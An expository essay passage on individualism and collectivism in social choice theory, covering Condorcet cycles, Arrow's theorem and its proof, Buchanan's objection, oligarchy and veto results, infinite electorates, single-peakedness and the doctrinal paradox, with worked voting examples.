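# Is the demos more than its members? Methodological individualism in social choice

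## Individualism, collectivism and the basic ideas of social choice

Social choice theory studies how a group reaches a decision based on what its members want or believe. Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered it in eighteenth-century France, and it grew in the twentieth century with the work of Kenneth Arrow, Duncan Black and Amartya Sen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, it covers groups ranging from committees, expert panels and courts to legislatures and whole electorates. The demos, a term from Greek, is the group of people entitled to take part in a democratic decision, whether or not they form an agent. Philosophers and social scientists have disagreed for well over a century about what such a group is. Roughly, individualists hold that there are only the members and what they think and do, while collectivists, more often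 called holists, hold that the group has some standing of its own.

Suppose a town of 10,000 voters holds a referendum on whether to build a bridge or keep its ferry, and 5,200 vote for the bridge. One newspaper reports that the people chose the bridge. Another reports that more individuals voted for the bridge than for the ferry. The first report could mean more than the second in several ways. It could mean that the town had a rule that the larger number wins. If the town had required a two-thirds majority, the second report would still be true but the first would be false. It could also mean that the decision binds the 4,800 who voted for the ferry, so that they too must pay for the bridge. Or it could mean that the town itself now prefers the bridge, in something like the way a person does, so that it makes sense to ask whether this preference fits with last year's vote on the budget,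 or what the town would want if someone proposed a tunnel. An individualist can accept the rule and the obligation without much trouble, so the dispute is over whether the town itself has a preference.

### Three claims under one name

The word "individualism" covers at least three claims, and people often defend one with reasons that support another. Ontological individualism is the view that social facts consist only of individuals, their attitudes and their relations. Methodological individualism is the view that social scientists should explain social phenomena by the attitudes and actions of individuals. Normative individualism is the view that we should judge collective arrangements only by what they do for individuals.

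Someone can be an individualist about what exists without being one about explanation or value. Suppose a fishing port votes to keep paying for its old harbour. One observer may grant that the vote consists of nothing but residents, their attitudes and their relations, and still think high unemployment best explains the result, since with jobs so scarce almost any collection of residents would have produced the same majority. This observer accepts ontological individualism but rejects explanatory individualism. Another observer may insist on tracing the result to the reasons of particular voters, yet think the port decided well because its fishing tradition deserves to survive, even if every resident would live better without it. This observer is an individualist about what exists and about explanation, but a collectivist about value.

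To infer how society should be explained from what it is made of, one needs a further argument that the best explanation of a thing always lies at the level of its parts. It is especially tempting to skip that argument, a mistake that Van Bouwel's *Dimensions of the Methodological Individualism/Holism Debate* calls the ontological fallacy. One of its examples is J. W. N. Watkins, a student of Karl Popper, who in 1952 inferred methodological individualism from the truism that people create all social phenomena, but soon withdrew the inference. Another is Pierre Demeulenaere, who made much the same inference in 2011.

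Of the three claims, the ontological one has the fewest opponents. *Ontological Individualism Reconsidered* reports that almost everyone accepts it, but argues that it is false unless it is weakened into physicalism, the view that physical facts fix all the others. Voting might supply a counterexample, since a flood that carries off a ballot box before the count may change the declared winner without changing any voter's attitude. *Rescuing Ontological Individualism* replies that objections based on material things lose their force once philosophers look at what social science studies rather than at the metaphysics of ordinary objects. This dispute matters little for most questions about voting, because neither side claims that the town is anything more than its people, their dealings with each other and their ballot boxes.

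Hodgson (2007), in *Meanings of Methodological Individualism*, points out that nobody has yet explained a social phenomenon in terms of individuals alone. The explanations that work also mention relations between individuals. Hodgson thinks this brings in social structure, in which case the name "individualism" is one-sided. Whether a voting rule counts as an individual fact depends on whether one treats such relations as individual facts or as social structure.

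### Weber, Schumpeter and the spirit of the people

The economist Joseph Schumpeter introduced the phrase "methodological individualism", in German in 1908 and in English a year later. The sociologist Max Weber worked out the doctrine, above all in *Economy and Society* (1922). Both took sides in a dispute that had begun in the 1880s between Carl Menger, founder of the Austrian school of economics, and Gustav Schmoller, head of the German Historical School. Schmoller described a national economy as the habits and arrangements of a people acting as a whole, "dominated by the spirit of this people", in a passage Bulle translates in *Methodological Individualism*. On this view, the whole directs the parts, and individuals of one people behave alike because a common spirit and common material causes make them do so.

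Schumpeter himself had a narrower target, the notion of "social value". Economists such as J. B. Clark and Friedrich von Wieser had begun to write as if society set a worth on goods and market prices expressed it. In *On the Concept of Social Value*, Schumpeter (1909) answered that society has "no brain or nerves in a physical sense" and so cannot feel wants. Even when people want battleships purely for the sake of the community, the wants are their own. Prices do not add up to a communal valuation either, because they depend on who has money. A want that is very important from the social standpoint can go unmet when those who feel it are poor.

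Schumpeter did, however, allow an exception that bears directly on voting. He wrote that wants are properly social when the whole community asserts them consciously and jointly. He also listed conditions under which market prices would match a community's own valuations, including that its members meet to express their wants and that everyone's wants count equally, regardless of wealth. A town meeting comes fairly close to meeting these two conditions, but a market meets neither. The 1909 argument therefore does not apply to the demos without changes, and Schumpeter needed other arguments when he later attacked the idea of a popular will.

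The two men also had different reasons for starting from individuals. Schumpeter found it convenient for the theory of prices. In the 1908 chapter, which Bulle includes in translation, he admits that social influences determine what individuals do but says that this makes no difference to his purpose. Weber, by contrast, told the economist Robert Liefmann in a letter, which Van Bouwel quotes, that he had become a sociologist to end "the mischievous enterprise which still operates with collectivist notions". For Weber, sociology seeks to understand action through the motives behind it, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* reconstructs his argument, only individuals have the beliefs and aims that make such understanding possible. The argument depends on that last premise, because if a government can believe that an early election would help it, and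 call one for that reason, Weber's method gives no reason to stop at individuals.

Neither Weber nor Schumpeter thought of people as self-made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts their view with atomism, which it illustrates with Thomas Hobbes's proposal to consider men as if they had sprung from the earth like mushrooms, fully grown and with no ties to each other. A methodological individualist can allow that a voter's loyalties come from family, church and union, as long as they explain the vote through their effect on what the voter thinks. Both men also denied that the method implied a political position. Schumpeter said that socialists could use it without contradicting themselves, and Weber called it a "tremendous misunderstanding" to read an individualistic system of values into it. The political individualism Schumpeter had in mind was a doctrine of freedom and free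 competition. It also differs from normative individualism, since a planner who would regulate every trade for the sake of the residents' welfare is a normative individualist but opposes laissez-faire.

Schmoller's kind of collectivism has almost died out, but milder forms survive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* describes the belief that nations or societies have causal powers that are independent of their members' powers and override them, a belief commentators often ascribe to Comte, Hegel and Marx. Bulle (2023) distinguishes the holism in which the whole drives its parts from a "holism of parts", in which the parts have some of their important properties only because they belong to the whole. For example, a mark on a piece of paper is a vote only because there is an electorate and an election. One can accept this without believing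 that a collective spirit directs the voters. Today's defenders of collective attitudes claim that members, suitably organised, can together make up something that has attitudes, without positing a group mind that exists independently of them.

### Profiles, rules and a committee of three

Social choice theory offers a way to state such claims exactly. Suppose the members of a group are numbered from 1 to *n* and each votes on a single proposal, with *v*ᵢ = 1 if member *i* votes yes and *v*ᵢ = −1 if *i* votes no. The list of everyone's votes, ⟨*v*₁, *v*₂, …, *v*ₙ⟩, is called a profile. In other problems the entries are rankings of candidates or judgements on propositions. *Complexities of Majority Voting*, an introductory text, remarks that a profile of preferences describes "public opinion" in the group. Public opinion in that sense is a list of individual opinions, not yet a single opinion.

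An aggregation rule is a function *f* that assigns a collective result to each profile. Majority rule returns 1 when the votes sum to more than zero, −1 when they sum to less, and 0, a tie, when they sum to zero. Dictatorship by member 3 always returns *v*₃. Three voters have 2³ = 8 possible profiles, so a rule for them is a table that lists a result for each profile. Each result can be yes, no or a tie, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible rules. The votes determine a collective result only once the group has chosen one of these rules.

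As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, each rule is also defined for a fixed set of people, so majority rule among two individuals and majority rule among three are different mathematical objects. The theory starts from a list of members and has no means of its own for determining who should be on it.

Now let a committee of three decide by majority on three separate proposals for a town.

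| | Park | Library | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | yes | no |
| Ben | yes | no | yes |
| Cara | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

The committee approves the park, the library and the pool, although Ann, Ben and Cara each wanted only two of them and were outvoted on the third. "In favour of all three projects" is therefore true of the committee but not of any member. Even so, the members' nine votes and the voting rule completely determine the result.

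### Supervenience and reduction

Philosophers call this sort of dependence supervenience. One set of facts supervenes on another if the first cannot differ unless the second does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on holism gives the example of a football club, which cannot turn into a golf club unless some of its members change their beliefs or the relations they stand in. The committee's programme supervenes on its members' votes in the same way, as long as the voting rule stays the same. If the committee switches to unanimity, the same nine votes approve nothing. The individual facts that determine the result must therefore include whatever puts majority rule in force, presumably the members' shared acceptance of it or the law of the town, which again raises Hodgson's question about relations and structure.

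The members' votes determine the committee's decisions, but what any member wanted cannot be inferred from the decisions alone. Three members voting yes or no on three projects can vote in 512 ways, and in 64 of these the committee approves all three projects. In one of the 64, every member wants all three projects, and in six, including the one in the table, no member wants all three.

Reduction is a stronger relation than supervenience. A claim about a group reduces to claims about individuals when one can derive it from them using a general account of how the two are connected. The committee's programme is reducible because, given the rule, "the committee is in favour of all three" is equivalent to "for each project, at least two of the three voted yes". So a property can belong to a group and to none of its members and still be reducible, and a case like this one is not enough to show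 that group attitudes are irreducible. The football club is harder to reduce because the beliefs and relations that would make a set of people a football club are open-ended, and it is far from obvious that any formula in terms of individuals picks out all of them and nothing else. In a case like that, supervenience may hold while reduction fails.

Accepting reduction still leaves room for disagreement about what it implies. Baumann (2024), in *The Social and the Individual*, argues that social facts reduce to individual behaviour but are not identical to it. Di Iorio attacks the widespread idea that methodological individualism requires reductionism.

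### What the dispute is about

Once we set aside the group mind, the argument about the demos divides into several questions that people tend to ask together. One is whether the group has coherent attitudes. The committee of three does, because wanting a park, a library and a pool involves no contradiction, but nothing said so far guarantees that majority voting will always produce coherent attitudes. Another question is whether one can derive the group's attitudes from those of its members, and in the committee's case one can.

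Whether the group acts is a separate question. In philosophy, an agent must have attitudes and act on them. A pollster can compute the average view of a country's adults on immigration from their individual answers, and that average may be coherent, but it does not act. Depositors who all withdraw their savings on the same morning can bring down a bank without sharing a plan or any view about what should happen to it.

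The final question is whether mentioning the group explains anything, and the answer need not depend on whether the group is an agent. A rise in unemployment may explain a rise in crime, although nobody thinks an unemployment rate is an agent. Conversely, someone could accept that a cabinet is an agent and still believe that a longer account of its ministers would explain everything it does. List and Spiekermann (2013), in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, agree with individualists that political phenomena result from individual attitudes and behaviour. They side with holists only about regularities that persist when the individual details change.

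## Collective preference: Condorcet's cycle, Arrow's theorem and Buchanan's objection

The committee that approved a park, a library and a pool could carry out all three decisions because the projects did not compete. In *Hayek, Arrow, and the Problems of Democratic Decision-Making*, Boettke and Leeson describe a city council with a harder choice. It has one vacant lot near downtown, which can become a public park, a parking garage or an elementary school, and its three members rank the options as follows.

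| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor 1 | park | garage | school |
| Councillor 2 | garage | school | park |
| Councillor 3 | school | park | garage |

Suppose the council compares the options two at a time. Councillors 1 and 3 prefer the park to the garage, so the park wins 2–1. Councillors 1 and 2 prefer the garage to the school, so the garage wins 2–1. We would expect a person with these preferences to prefer the park to the school, but Councillors 2 and 3 prefer the school to the park. This is a majority cycle, a pattern in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Condorcet published the discovery in 1785. No option is a Condorcet winner, meaning one that beats every other option in pairwise majority votes. Whatever the council builds, two of its three members would have preferred the same alternative.

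If the council first votes between two of the options and then between the winner and the third, the third option always wins. A chair who wants the garage can therefore get it by holding the first vote between the park and the school.

Three people with strict rankings of three options can produce 216 profiles, and only 12 of them give a cycle. Real electorates may produce cycles more or less often than that, but a rule that has to work whatever people prefer must handle all 216.

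### Arrow's five conditions

Kenneth Arrow wanted to know whether some other rule would do better. In his 1950 article *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, he worked through the same cycle. He wrote that if "the community is to be regarded as behaving rationally" and it prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C. His book *Social Choice and Individual Values* followed in 1951. Earlier writers had mostly studied the properties of particular voting rules, whereas Arrow started with the properties and asked which rules have them.

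In Arrow's framework, each person's preferences form a weak ordering, which is complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options *x* and *y*, she weakly prefers *x* to *y*, or *y* to *x*, or both, in which case she is indifferent. Transitivity means that if she weakly prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, she also weakly prefers *x* to *z*. Three options allow 13 such orderings, six without ties and seven with them, so three people can produce 13³ = 2,197 profiles, or combinations of individual orderings. "Society prefers *x* to *y*" is shorthand for the aggregation rule ranking *x* above *y*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* point out that this way of speaking is compatible with groups having beliefs and desires of their own but does not presuppose it.

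The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in the form that has become standard.

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible list of weak orderings, one for each member.
- Collective rationality, which the encyclopedia calls Social Ordering: the result is always a weak ordering of the options.
- Weak Pareto: if every member strictly prefers *x* to *y*, so does society.
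- Independence: if everyone's preferences between *x* and *y* are the same in two profiles, so is the collective preference between *x* and *y*.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person such that, for every profile and every pair *x* and *y*, society strictly prefers *x* to *y* whenever that person does.

Arrow proved that if there are at least three options and a finite number of people, no rule meets all five.

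Pairwise majority voting meets every condition except collective rationality. The Borda count, which gives each option points for its place in each person's ranking, always produces an ordering but violates independence. Suppose three voters rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. With two points for first place and one for second, B beats A by 7 to 6. If the two voters now move C to the bottom, A beats B by 8 to 7, although nobody has changed her mind about A and B.

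A dictator in Arrow's sense need not have any power. In the encyclopedia's example, Zelig has no opinions and adopts those of whoever sits nearest. On a three-member committee that votes by majority, he always has one ally and so always wins, although he only follows. Unrestricted domain makes the non-dictatorship condition more sensible, because it includes profiles where the dictator disagrees with everyone else and still prevails.

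### Why the conditions conflict

The usual proof of Arrow's theorem uses decisive coalitions. A coalition is decisive over a pair of options *x* and *y* if, whenever all its members prefer *x* to *y*, society does too, whatever everyone else prefers. By weak Pareto, the coalition of all members of society is decisive over every pair. The proof shrinks this coalition until one person remains, in two steps that *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (2022) calls field expansion and group contraction.

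Field expansion shows that a coalition decisive over one pair is decisive over all pairs. Suppose society prefers *a* to *b* whenever everyone in coalition G does and everyone else has the opposite preference. Let *x* and *y* be two other options, and suppose the members of G rank the four options *x*, *a*, *b*, *y*, from best to worst. Everyone outside G prefers *x* to *a*, *b* to *a* and *b* to *y*, and may rank *x* and *y* against each other in any way. Society prefers *x* to *a* by weak Pareto, *a* to *b* by the assumption about G, and *b* to *y* by weak Pareto again. By transitivity, it prefers *x* to *y*. Since outsiders' preferences between *x* and *y* were unrestricted, independence implies that society prefers *x* to *y* whenever all members of G do. Similar profiles cover pairs that include *a* or *b*.

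To prove group contraction, we split a decisive coalition of two or more people into two parts, G₁ and G₂, and use the rankings of the three councillors. G₁ ranks park, garage, school. G₂ ranks garage, school, park. Everyone outside the coalition ranks school, park, garage. All of G₁ and G₂ prefer the garage to the school, so society does too. If society also prefers the garage to the park, only G₂ shares that preference, so by field expansion G₂ is decisive over every pair. Otherwise society ranks the park at least as high as the garage. Since the garage is above the school, transitivity puts the park above the school. Only G₁ has that preference, so G₁ is decisive over every pair. One of the two parts is therefore always decisive on its own.

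In a town of 10,000 voters, repeatedly halving the decisive coalition leaves one person after at most fourteen steps. That person is a dictator, which Arrow's non-dictatorship condition forbids.

The argument uses collective rationality in three ways. Field expansion relies on the transitivity of strict preference. Group contraction relies on completeness, because society must either prefer the garage or rank the park at least as high. It also relies on a stronger kind of transitivity, by which if x is at least as good as y, and y is better than z, then x is better than z. Majority voting on the council makes every pair of councillors decisive but no single councillor, which is possible only because majority voting can produce a cycle.

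Recent work makes the link between Arrow's theorem and Condorcet's cycle exact. According to *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko, 2026), D'Antoni proved for strict preferences that every rule satisfying weak Pareto, independence and non-dictatorship produces a cycle on some profile. Livson and Prokopenko extended the result to preferences with ties, where some steps in a cycle may be ties. Arrow's theorem is also a special case of results about how groups form judgements.

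### Buchanan's objection

The economist James Buchanan thought Arrow was wrong to require collective rationality. In *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets* (1954), he argued that calling a group rational or irrational treats it as an organism with values of its own. Anyone who believes in such an organism should judge it by its own values and has no reason to construct them from the citizens' rankings, while anyone who doesn't has nothing left to call rational or irrational. Voting and markets, he wrote, rest on a philosophy of individualism "which presumes no social utility" (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2017). On this view the council's cycle is not a defect, because a different majority decided each of the three votes and no member contradicted herself.

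In *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) restated the objection within a theory of politics they classify as methodologically individualistic. Their fourth chapter, *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, treats a group decision as the result of applying an agreed rule to individual choices. Unless one adopts "some organic conception of the social group", they see no reason to expect the results to be ordered, or to want them to be even if better rules could achieve it. They do assume that individuals have transitive preferences, because they think economic and political life would otherwise be inexplicable.

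In one of Buchanan and Tullock's examples, a resident who votes to hire municipal policemen should vote for more of them if their wages fall. The town's decisions cannot test this prediction directly, because they depend on how a voting rule combines the residents' preferences. Buchanan and Tullock also accept that a social scientist may postulate shared goals and call a decision rational if it serves those goals, but they think this gives little guidance where people want different things from politics.

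They also see a difficulty in their own position. If decisions are only the output of a rule, someone must have chosen the rule, and that choice was also a group decision. They stop the regress by requiring, at least in theory, that everyone consent to the constitution. Each person may then agree to less demanding rules for everyday business, because unanimity is hard to reach.

### Arrow's reply

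In the 1963 edition of his book, Arrow gave a different reason for collective rationality: if society has an ordering, its choice does not depend on the path it takes. Charles Plott made the idea precise ten years later, in work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Suppose the council divides its options into smaller sets, picks a winner from each and then chooses among the winners. If it starts with {park, garage} and {garage, school}, the winners are the park and the garage, and the council builds the park. If it starts with {park, school} and {garage, school}, the winners are the school and the garage, and the council builds the garage, even though no councillor has changed her mind.

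This reason does not assume that society is an organism. Councillor 3, who likes the garage least, can object on her own behalf if the town gets a garage because of how somebody grouped the options, and a normative individualist can agree with her. Buchanan was right that Arrow's original reason drew on the rationality of persons, but one can want consistency from a group without believing that the group has a mind.

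How consistent a group's ranking must be depends partly on what its members are trying to do together. Boettke and Leeson compare Arrow's argument with that of Friedrich Hayek, who wrote in 1944 that a government with a single plan for the economy must rank every need against every other, while scales of value exist only in individual minds. A planning board cannot allocate steel by a cyclical ranking. Much less consistency is enough for a council that makes a few unrelated decisions a year, which is closer to Buchanan's picture of politics.

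Buchanan also saw an advantage in cycles. In *Politics Without Romance*, quoted by Econlib (2013), he wrote that a stable outcome under majority rule would mean "the permanent imposition of the majority's will on the outvoted minority". He asked whether a guaranteed rotation of outcomes would not be better, because the losers of one round could then join the majority in a later one. The council example gives his view some support, because each councillor belongs to two of the three majorities. In a 1977 passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2020), he and Richard Wagner applied the point to politicians, arguing that someone who stays in office by pleasing a different majority on each issue need not behave as consistently as a person choosing for herself.

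Rotation only works, however, if the group can vote again and reverse its decision. A council won't turn a school into a park and back every few years, and if it decides only once, a cycle lets whoever sets the order of the votes determine the outcome. Cycles also don't help the minorities that most need protection, those that face the same solid majority on every question, because a majority whose members all share one ranking produces no cycle.

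### Asking less of the group

If collective rationality is too strong a requirement, one can weaken it and see which rules become available. Plott showed that path independence does not require a full ordering, only that collective preference be complete and quasi-transitive, which means that strict preference is transitive but indifference may not be. Society could then be indifferent between *x* and *y*, and between *y* and *z*, but still prefer *x* to *z*.

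In 1969 Sen found a rule of this kind that meets all of Arrow's other conditions. Society prefers *x* to *y* if somebody does and nobody has the opposite preference, and otherwise it is indifferent. On the council's profile the rule declares a three-way tie. Sen did not expect people to like it, and Allan Gibbard soon proved that every such rule is an oligarchy. When the oligarchs all strictly prefer one option to another, society does too, and society never strictly prefers one option to another if even one oligarch strictly prefers the second. Gibbard named these rules after the *liberum veto*, which let a single deputy block the business of the old Polish parliament.

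Revisiting the proof shows where the oligarchs come from. Group contraction fails, because a tie between the park and the garage no longer puts the park above the school. Field expansion still holds, and the members common to any two decisive coalitions are themselves decisive. The people who belong to every decisive coalition therefore form the smallest one. Each of them has a veto. If society could ever overrule her, everyone else together would be decisive, and she would not belong to every decisive coalition. *Arrovian juntas* derives Arrow's dictator as the special case of a single oligarch. With two or more oligarchs, a disagreement between them leaves society with no strict preference, which an ordering without ties does not allow.

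If the rule is to treat all voters alike, everybody must be an oligarch. In the town that voted on a bridge, one ferry owner could then prevent a collective preference for building it. Most theorists do not count this as an escape from Arrow's theorem. It should trouble Buchanan less, since he and Tullock made unanimity their standard for choosing a constitution. But they did not propose to run a town by unanimity, and the majority voting they analysed as an everyday rule brings back the cycles.

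Acyclicity is a still weaker demand, which excludes only cycles of strict preference. It guarantees that among any finite number of options at least one is unbeaten. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) discusses a theorem that Blau and Deb proved in 1977 about acyclic rules that satisfy independence, neutrality (the rule treats all options alike) and monotonicity (extra support never harms an option). Under such a rule, if the electorate is divided into at least as many coalitions as there are options, at least one of those coalitions has a veto. For example, with five candidates and 10,000 voters in blocs of 2,000, at least one bloc has a veto, and if the rule also treats all voters alike, any group of 2,000 voters has one.

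The reason is a larger version of Condorcet's profile. Suppose the first of five blocs ranks the candidates A, B, C, D, E, and each later bloc moves the previous bloc's top candidate to the bottom, so the second ranks them B, C, D, E, A. Four of the five blocs then prefer A to B, four prefer B to C, and likewise for C to D, D to E, and E to A. If no bloc had a veto, each of these majorities would get its way, and the collective preference would be a cycle.

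Relaxing other conditions slightly does not always help. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) proves that some voters still have vetoes under rules that may leave some pairs of options unranked and that satisfy only a weakened form of independence. The proof assumes that the collective preference is transitive, weak Pareto holds and there are at least four options. Split Cycle, the method at the centre of *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, avoids vetoes by combining acyclicity with a different weakening of independence. It disregards the victory with the smallest margin in every majority cycle, so whether A defeats B can depend on how people rank C.

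Buchanan's objection therefore removes less of the difficulty than it seems to. Even if society need not be as consistent as a person, much weaker demands still lead to vetoes, so long as the rule compares options strictly pair by pair. Avoiding these vetoes while keeping majority voting means giving up even the demand for an unbeaten option and accepting whatever the procedure delivers. Anyone who takes this position must then explain to the losers who controls the procedure.

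### Infinite societies and the invisible dictator

Arrow's proof also depends on the number of people being finite, since otherwise the splitting of coalitions need never end. Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that an infinite society can have a rule that satisfies all five conditions. Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann then worked out what such rules have in common. As *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023) explains, under any rule that meets Arrow's conditions other than non-dictatorship, the decisive coalitions form an ultrafilter. This is a family of sets with four properties:

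- The empty set does not belong to it.
- If a set belongs to it, so does every larger set that includes that set.
- If two sets belong to it, so does their overlap.
- For any set of voters, either that set or the set of all remaining voters belongs to it.

In a finite society, every ultrafilter consists of all the sets that contain one particular person, and that person is the dictator. An infinite society also has ultrafilters with no such person.

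Suppose there are infinitely many voters, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Under a rule of the second kind no finite coalition is decisive, so the first million voters can never get their way against all the rest. But if the even-numbered voters want a bridge and the odd-numbered voters want a ferry, one side wins, and it also wins every other dispute between evens and odds. If the evens are decisive, they can be divided into the multiples of four and the rest, and again one part is decisive. This division can continue forever, giving ever narrower decisive coalitions but never a single decisive voter.

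The decisive coalitions narrow towards what Kirman and Sondermann called an "invisible dictator". *Differentiating Infinite Voting Populations using Ultrafilters* (2016) places it in the Stone–Čech compactification of the set of voters, a larger mathematical space that contains the actual voters and an extra point for each ultrafilter without a dictator. The collective ranking is the one this extra point would have if it were a voter who always agreed with the decisive coalition.

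The invisible dictator is none of the members and its preferences are coherent, but it is not the demos itself. It has no preferences apart from those of actual voters, and a rule that always favours the evens over the odds is hardly democratic. Nor could anyone use the rule to count votes. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* shows, without assuming the axiom of choice, that Fishburn's result is equivalent to the existence of a dictator-free ultrafilter on every infinite set. The usual proof that such ultrafilters exist relies on the axiom of choice and gives no instructions for finding one.

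### Options on a line

A more practical solution keeps collective rationality and restricts voters' preferences. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed on one line so that, on either side of her favourite, each voter likes options less the further away they are. Suppose five residents must decide whether to spend 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 thousand dollars on a playground.

| | Ranking from best to worst |
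|---|---|
| Ann | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 |
| Ben | 20, 30, 10, 40, 50 |
| Cara | 30, 40, 20, 50, 10 |
| Dev | 50, 40, 30, 20, 10 |
| Eva | 50, 40, 30, 20, 10 |

The favourites, in order, are 10, 20, 30, 50 and 50, so Cara is the median voter, with two people on each side of her. Cara, Dev and Eva prefer 30 to any lower option, and Ann, Ben and Cara prefer it to any higher one, so 30 is the Condorcet winner. The other pairwise votes complete the collective ranking, which is 30, 40, 20, 50, 10. This is also Cara's ranking, but she is not a dictator, because if Eva's favourite dropped to 20, the median would be 20 and Ann, Ben and Eva would outvote her.

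Duncan Black proved in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences, majority voting always yields an ordering, with the median voter's favourite at the top. With an even number, ties can prevent an ordering, but adding one fixed imaginary ballot restores it. The council's preferences over its vacant lot are not single-peaked under any arrangement of the options. When three options are placed on a line, no voter with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one last, but the park, the garage and the school are each the last choice of one councillor.

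The five residents disagree about the amount, Ann and Eva most of all, but they all see the decision as one about how much to spend. An individualist can point out that the order in the collective ranking comes from this pattern in the members' preferences and does not require a group that thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that discussion sometimes brings people's preferences closer to such a pattern. Nida-Rümelin (1991), in *Zur Philosophie der Demokratie*, doubts that single-peakedness helps much. He thinks preferences usually lack this pattern, especially when people judge options by several standards at once, and that requiring citizens to have such preferences would restrict their sovereignty.

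### Democracy without a collective actor

Nida-Rümelin, a German philosopher, uses Arrow's theorem to argue against what he calls the identity theory of democracy, which holds that democratic voting creates a collective actor whose decisions aggregate the citizens' interests. He argues that collective rationality is a condition on an actor, so anyone who imposes it has a collective actor in mind, even if implicitly. He regards the other four conditions as minimal requirements for a democratic procedure. Since no procedure meets all five, he concludes that democracy cannot consist in forming such an actor. He suspects that the idea of a collective actor is left over from when political thinkers transferred sovereignty from the prince to the people.

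Nida-Rümelin and Buchanan both connect the demand for an ordering with belief in a collective actor. Buchanan thinks the demand makes no sense and that Arrow's theorem therefore doesn't threaten democracy. Nida-Rümelin thinks that many people hold a theory of democracy on which the demand does make sense, and that the theorem refutes this theory on its own terms.

He finds further support in Sen's liberal paradox, in which a prude and his lewd neighbour have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* between them. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it to his neighbour. The neighbour would most like the prude to read it, would next like to read it himself, and thinks it worst if nobody does. Both therefore prefer "the prude" to "the neighbour". But if each may decide about his own reading, "nobody" beats "the prude", and "the neighbour" beats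 "nobody". Respecting both unanimity and a minimum of personal freedom thus produces a cycle. To avoid it, Nida-Rümelin follows Robert Nozick in treating rights as limits on what the group may decide, not as evidence of what it prefers.

He replaces the collective actor with accepted rules about how decisions are made. Suppose some hikers agree beforehand that Karl will decide for everyone if the weather turns dangerous. It does, and Karl decides that they will go down a steep slope by rope. Peter is convinced that the long walk down the north side would be safer, and he could get his way by refusing to move. The agreement gives him a reason to comply that he would otherwise lack, even though the rule makes Karl a dictator. In the same way, a citizen who voted for *x* can accept a majority decision for *y* and still think that *x* was better. On this account, the decision binds her because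 it follows rules that she and the others accept, and we don't need to find a will of the people behind it.

This is a plausible account of why decisions bind, but the theorem does not exclude every kind of collective actor. Nida-Rümelin's argument needs independence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as surprising how little anyone has said to justify that condition. In its example from the 2000 American presidential election, independence would forbid using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to determine whether they collectively preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush, although Nader was on the ballot. Without independence, a society could use the Borda count, which gives a complete and transitive ranking on every profile. The theorem also applies only to collective preferences that a fixed rule computes from the members' rankings, so it leaves open whether a group could arrive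 at coherent aims in another way, for example by noticing a conflict between its decisions and revising one of them.

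## Collective judgement: how consistent members can produce an inconsistent group

Groups often have to decide what is true as well as what to do. A court makes findings, a commission of inquiry names causes, and a central bank publishes forecasts. In the simplest case, each member accepts or rejects a proposition, and the group must do the same. Majority judgements can conflict when the answer to one yes-or-no question depends on the answers to two others, whereas Condorcet's conflict between majority preferences requires three options.

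The standard example comes from Kornhauser and Sager's *The One and the Many* (1993). Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if he had an obligation under a valid contract and his conduct breached it.

| | Obligation? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
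| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Judge 3 thinks there was no valid contract, but that the defendant's conduct would have broken one like the plaintiff describes. Each judge applies the law correctly. Yet one majority finds an obligation, another finds a breach, and a third denies the liability that follows from those findings.

A judge can answer the first two questions in four ways, and her answer to the third then follows from the law, so three judges can produce 64 profiles. Only six give a contradiction. In each of the six, one judge says yes to both questions, one only to the first and one only to the second.

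The court's decision depends on what the judges vote on. The defendant wins 2–1 if they vote only on liability, but loses if they vote separately on the obligation and the breach and the court applies the law to the results. Kornhauser and Sager called this divergence the doctrinal paradox.

Kornhauser and Sager first described this problem in 1986, at the end of *Unpacking the Court*, with a criminal appeal. A convicted man asks for a reversal on two grounds, that his confession was coerced and that the jury was improperly selected. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. If the court votes ground by ground, each ground fails 2–1 and the conviction stands, although two of the three judges think the trial was unfair. Kornhauser and Sager found this result unfair to the defendant, but also saw that voting ground by ground can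 help a court treat similar cases alike.

The same article has a milder example. A court of three judges with different theories of free speech upholds a ban on misleading advertisements but strikes down bans on leaflets in public places and on corporate campaigning in referendums. No judge voted for that combination, and it may not follow from any single principle. But if each judge sticks to her own theory, the court will decide the same kind of case the same way every time. Kornhauser and Sager call such a court consistent but possibly incoherent. Unlike the contract court's three verdicts, its three rulings are compatible with one another, as are the committee's decisions to build a park, a library and a pool.

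### From legal doctrine to reasons in general

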